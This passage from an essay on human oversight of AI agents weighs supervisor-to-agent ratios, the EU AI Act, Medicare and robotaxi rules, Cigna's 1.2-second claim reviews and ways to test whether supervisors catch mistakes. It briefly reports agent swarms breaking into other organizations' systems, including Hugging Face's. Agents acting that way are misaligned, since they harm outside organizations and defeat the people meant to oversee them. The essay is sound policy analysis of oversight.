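Rules also pile up, because people add new ones after mistakes and have no reason to delete the old ones. Once a month, the supervisor can remove one rule from a test copy of the instructions, rerun the last five days' claims with payments switched off, and read about ten of the decisions that change. If none change, the rule may be unnecessary. Removing the opened-box rule would turn the pan refusals into payments, and the supervisor might then read one and wonder about the phone call. The test is unreliable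 for limits that guard against rare fraud, because five days of claims may contain no fraud, and the limits would then look useless even if they were essential.

The full budget takes about 59 minutes a day. If the supervisor keeps three hours for audits, that leaves 121 minutes for escalated claims, enough for about 27 agents instead of 40. Once the agents have proved reliable, the retailer could instead let them decide late returns, which would free 144 minutes a day. The supervisor would then lose daily practice in judging excuses, so some of the claims they settle by hand should be late returns.

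The retailer may prefer to use the freed time to oversee more agents. If agents escalate only suspected fraud, the span formula allows one supervisor to oversee 200 of them, which would settle 3,000 claims a day. The supervisor would still have time to audit only 30 of those claims, about one in a hundred, and would have no time for any of the countermeasures.

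## What the law asks of the person in charge

The European Union's AI Act wouldn't stop the retailer from putting one supervisor in charge of 200 refund agents. It requires human oversight of some AI systems but doesn't limit how many one person can oversee. A few narrower rules do set limits, for doctors who direct anesthesia and for people who watch driverless taxis. Any such law can fail when a company names a supervisor, gives them a stop button and files their approvals, but the supervisor has no real chance of noticing a mistake.

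### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 covers AI systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, mainly puts duties on the companies that design them. They must make it possible for people to oversee each system effectively while it is in use, with measures that suit its risks, autonomy and context. They must also enable the people in charge of oversight, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

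- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for unexpected behavior
- stay aware that they may rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse what it produces
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt

A separate provision, Article 26, requires the organization using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

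Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets no limit on how many AI systems one person may oversee. It specifies a number of people only for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police, border and asylum work. The rule doesn't limit how many matches each person may review.

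A supervisor of forty agents could have all five abilities but use them on only one claim in ten. A regulator could object that this isn't effective oversight, but Article 14 gives no way to measure effectiveness.

The article doesn't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. It will apply from December 2, 2027 to systems for listed sensitive uses, such as education and the administration of justice, and from August 2, 2028 to systems in regulated products, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. Companies often change the model their agents run on, and it isn't obvious when that counts as a significant design change.

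Refunds aren't on the list of sensitive uses, so Article 14 probably won't cover the retailer. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) points out that most of the Act's duties apply only to high-risk systems, and many agents aren't high-risk. It also describes the oversight provisions as ill-suited to systems meant to work largely without people. This criticism seems right about monitoring, but Article 14 doesn't require anyone to approve each action, so a company could try to comply with audits and a reliable way to stop the agents.

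### Two rules that set a number

Medicare, the US public health insurance program mainly for people over 65, pays an anesthesiologist for directing other staff only if the doctor directs no more than four cases at once. The federal regulation that sets this limit, 42 CFR 415.110, also requires the doctor to do certain things for each patient, including prescribing the anesthesia plan, taking part in its most demanding stages, checking on the patient frequently and staying available for emergencies.

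Medicare's four-case limit is a condition of payment, so a doctor who takes a fifth case can still bill for "supervision", at a much lower rate. Medicare pays half the usual fee for each directed case, so a doctor earns about as much directing four cases as personally handling two. That gives doctors a reason to work at the maximum. However, Burns and colleagues found more deaths and complications when doctors oversaw three to four operations at once than when they oversaw one to two, all within the limit.

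The Chinese Ministry of Transport's *(Trial) Guidelines on Transportation Safety Services for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) require at least one remote safety officer for every three fully autonomous taxis. The operator must also ensure safety and get the city government's approval to run taxis without a safety officer on board. Remote officers must be able to take control of a vehicle and handle emergencies, and they need new training whenever its driving software changes. Local authorities may set stricter rules. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the guidelines, had seen no final version by October 2025.

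China has since changed other rules for driverless cars. Trivium China's *Shenzhen clears the way for city-wide driverless taxis* (2026) describes new rules that apply in Shenzhen from July 2026, and TechNode reports on a mandatory national safety standard that covers remote assistance and takes effect in July 2027. Neither measure clearly relaxes the one-to-three ratio.

Under that ratio, Waymo would have needed 1,000 remote officers on duty if all 3,000 of its cars were in service. It had about 70 assistants, but their job is different because they respond to queries from the car and don't take control of it. The Chinese ratio would leave many officers idle on an ordinary day, but in a blackout it would provide enough people even if a fifth of the cars needed help at once.

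### Whether to fix a ratio for agents

An inspector can enforce a legal limit on the number of agents per supervisor by counting, without waiting for an accident or understanding how the agents work. The limit also helps supervisors, who can point to it when an employer wants to add more agents instead of having to prove overload.

A legal limit on the number of agents per supervisor does not account for how hard the work is or what tools the supervisor has. By the earlier calculations, one person could oversee from five to two hundred refund agents, depending on the claims. Adding a good AI monitor would not change the legal limit.

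It is also much easier to change what counts as one agent than what counts as one operation or one taxi. If limited to twenty refund agents, the retailer could have each one settle twice as many claims. Lawmakers could instead limit the number of decisions that no person reads, but that limit would count a $20 refund the same as an accusation of fraud.

*It's the Agents, Stupid!* (Davenport, 2026) calls for outlawing large swarms of agents. Davenport, who has co-written a book on AI agents, argues that agents need a human in the loop and that a person can keep track of "perhaps fewer than ten." He cites incidents in which large groups of OpenAI's agents broke into other organizations' systems, including Hugging Face's, and a Google DeepMind paper that treats ease of monitoring as the most important condition for shared governance. The paper expresses hope that agents can monitor each other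 but acknowledges that how to do this is unsolved. Davenport thinks people will have to do the monitoring.

Agents that communicate become harder to follow as their number grows, and the Hugging Face attack is a good reason to worry about them. But Davenport offers no measurements to support a limit of ten. The limit would treat forty agents that settle separate claims the same as forty that plan together. It would also have prevented OpenAI from using the roughly 10,000 agents that, as Davenport acknowledges, solved the Navier–Stokes problem. A narrower law could restrict large groups of agents that can exchange messages or reach outside systems without anyone monitoring them.

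### Remote operators in the United States

The United States has no federal standards for the people who remotely assist driverless cars. A 2026 inquiry by Senator Edward J. Markey's office found that each of the seven companies it questioned had set its own. All seven refused to say how often their staff step in. Half of Waymo's remote assistants work overseas, and Waymo requires them to hold a local driver's license but not an American one. No other company in the inquiry used overseas staff.

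The average one-way delay between car and operator also varied, from about 100 milliseconds to at least 300. Waymo's was 150 milliseconds for its American staff and 250 for those overseas. The inquiry cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but nobody has established what delay is safe for an assistant who only gives advice. The distinction between driving and advising matters most at Tesla, whose staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles an hour.

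Markey's office makes a good case for disclosure but doesn't show that overseas assistants give worse advice. Without the number of operators per car or the number of requests, outsiders can't tell whether any company has enough staff.

California has regulated how companies respond to problems with driverless cars rather than how many cars one person may oversee. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) describes rules that since July 2026 have required companies to answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds, with someone who knows the car's situation. Remote assistants need training, a valid driver's license (a foreign one counts) and the ability to immobilize a car. If a driverless car gets stuck in a traffic lane and a person has to drive or retrieve it, the company must report how long it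 was there and whether several of its cars got stuck at once. The state can respond by reducing a company's fleet or operating hours, whereas before it could only suspend or revoke the permit.

A 30-second limit lets a company with better cars employ fewer people, which a fixed ratio wouldn't. But a company could meet the limit all year and then miss it during a blackout, when quick answers matter most. A wrong answer also meets the limit if it comes within 30 seconds.

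### Cigna's 1.2 seconds per claim

A case from before the spread of AI agents shows how little a person's approval can mean. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that the US health insurer Cigna used a system called PxDx to compare the billing code for a test or treatment with a list of diagnoses for which it would pay. If they didn't match, a company doctor could reject the claim in a batch with many others, without opening the patient's file. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

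Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said PxDx used simple code matching, not AI, to speed up payments for common, low-cost procedures. It added that the reviews took place after treatment, so they didn't deny anyone care. That may be true, but a rejected claim could still leave the patient with the bill.

Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023. In March 2025, a judge dismissed part of the case but let other claims continue, including claims that Cigna had broken the terms of health plans that required a medical director to decide whether care was necessary. At that point, no court had decided whether the reviews were lawful.

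At 1.2 seconds each, reviewing 300,000 rejections takes 100 hours. In that time, doctors could have spent six minutes on each of 1,000 randomly chosen rejections. If they had found no mistakes, they could have concluded that at most about 0.3% of all the rejections were wrong. The sample would have provided useful evidence about the rule, but the 1.2-second reviews accomplished almost nothing as checks on individual cases.

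Cigna might reply that a doctor doesn't need to read a file when the codes are enough to decide the claim. The retailer settles most of its claims by rule for the same reason, but it doesn't present those decisions as a person's judgment. If a contract or law requires a doctor to decide, a company that would rather use a rule has to get that requirement changed and then show that the rule works.

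Complaints couldn't be relied on to expose the problem either. According to ProPublica, Cigna estimated in one document that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx rejection.

### What would count as evidence

The law could require companies to prove that their supervisors can catch mistakes and act on them, instead of setting a ratio. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) write in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* that oversight "cannot be assumed from the mere presence of an operator." They reviewed 240 testing practices and argue that companies need a specific claim, evidence for it, and an argument connecting the two. They think the argument is usually the weak part for agents, because agents may behave differently in use than they did in tests.

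California already has a similar requirement for the cars themselves. The state DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that manufacturers must describe how their evidence supports their case for safety, but can choose which engineering standards to apply. A law on supervisors could work the same way.

For the refund supervisor, the evidence might look like this.

| Evidence | What the retailer would measure | What it could miss |
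|---|---|---|
| Review time | Share of reviews too short for anyone to have read the claim | A supervisor who keeps the claim open without reading it |
| Catch rate in reviews | Planted mistakes found among claims the supervisor reads | Mistakes in claims nobody reads |
| Overall catch rate | Planted mistakes found among all 600 daily claims | Mistakes unlike the planted ones |
| Power to stop | Time from the supervisor's order to the last payment, in an unannounced drill | Pressure from managers not to give the order |

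The two catch rates can be very different. Suppose the supervisor finds 75% of the mistakes in the claims they read. If the supervisor audits 30 of the 570 claims that the agents don't escalate, they catch only about 4% of the mistakes in that group. If an AI monitor flags 80% of the mistakes and the supervisor reads every flagged claim, the overall rate rises to about 60%. A regulator should ask for the overall rate, because a company could otherwise report the 75% and leave out how little the supervisor reads.

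As with the audits, a rate based on a few dozen planted mistakes would be uncertain. A company that chose its own test could also make the mistakes easy to spot, so someone outside the refund department should choose and plant them. The results also go out of date. Richard and colleagues note that an agent with a memory can change even when nobody updates it, and they suggest deciding in advance when evidence expires. The retailer could repeat the test every six months and whenever it changes the model.

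To check that the supervisor really has the power to stop the agents, a regulator should examine past stops as well as the drill. The stop button offers little protection if managers restarted the agents each time before anyone found the cause, or if the supervisor got a bad performance review for the delay.

This evidence is harder to check than a ratio, and a small company may struggle to produce it. A regulator could combine the two approaches by setting a low default limit and letting companies exceed it once they have evidence. The retailer might start at a default limit of four agents, whose claims the supervisor can read in full, and add more as the test results come in.

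### When the supervisor takes the blame

Putting a person in charge can also give a company someone to blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compared such people to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the passengers. In a moral crumple zone, a person with limited control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system and the company behind it.

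One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light in the control room seemed to show that a valve had closed, but it showed only that the signal to close it had been sent. The valve was stuck open. The operators made mistakes, but early accounts put much of the blame on them and little on the designers of the controls.

The fatal crash of an Uber test car in Arizona in 2018 partly fits the same description. The backup driver, who had been looking at a phone, later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors didn't charge Uber, although federal investigators criticized its safety practices, including its failure to deal with drivers' tendency to stop paying attention. Some months before the crash, Uber had reduced the number of people in each test car from two to one. The driver could have prevented the crash by watching the road, but had no say in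 the decision to work alone.

The refund supervisor could end up in the same position. Suppose they ask to cut their agents from 40 to 27 so they have time to investigate refusals, and a manager says no. Months later, the agents turn out to have wrongly accused dozens of customers of fraud. The supervisor's name is on every daily report, but the manager turned down the request verbally in a meeting. The retailer should record who set the number of agents and what the supervisor said about it, and hold the supervisor responsible only for what they had the time and authority to prevent.

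Customers will usually seek compensation from the company. In a 2024 Canadian case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for what it had told a passenger. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) describes it as an open question whether companies that use agents should face strict liability, meaning they would have to pay for harm even if they weren't careless.

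Under strict liability, the retailer would owe the same for a wrongful accusation whether one person oversaw four agents or 200. The retailer would then have a reason to choose a span that keeps such mistakes rare, and no regulator would need to set one. Blycha and colleagues warn that companies may avoid using agents if they have no practical way to manage or insure that risk. Strict liability also does little about small losses. Few customers would sue over a $60 pan, so the retailer would rarely have to pay for refusing to refund one.
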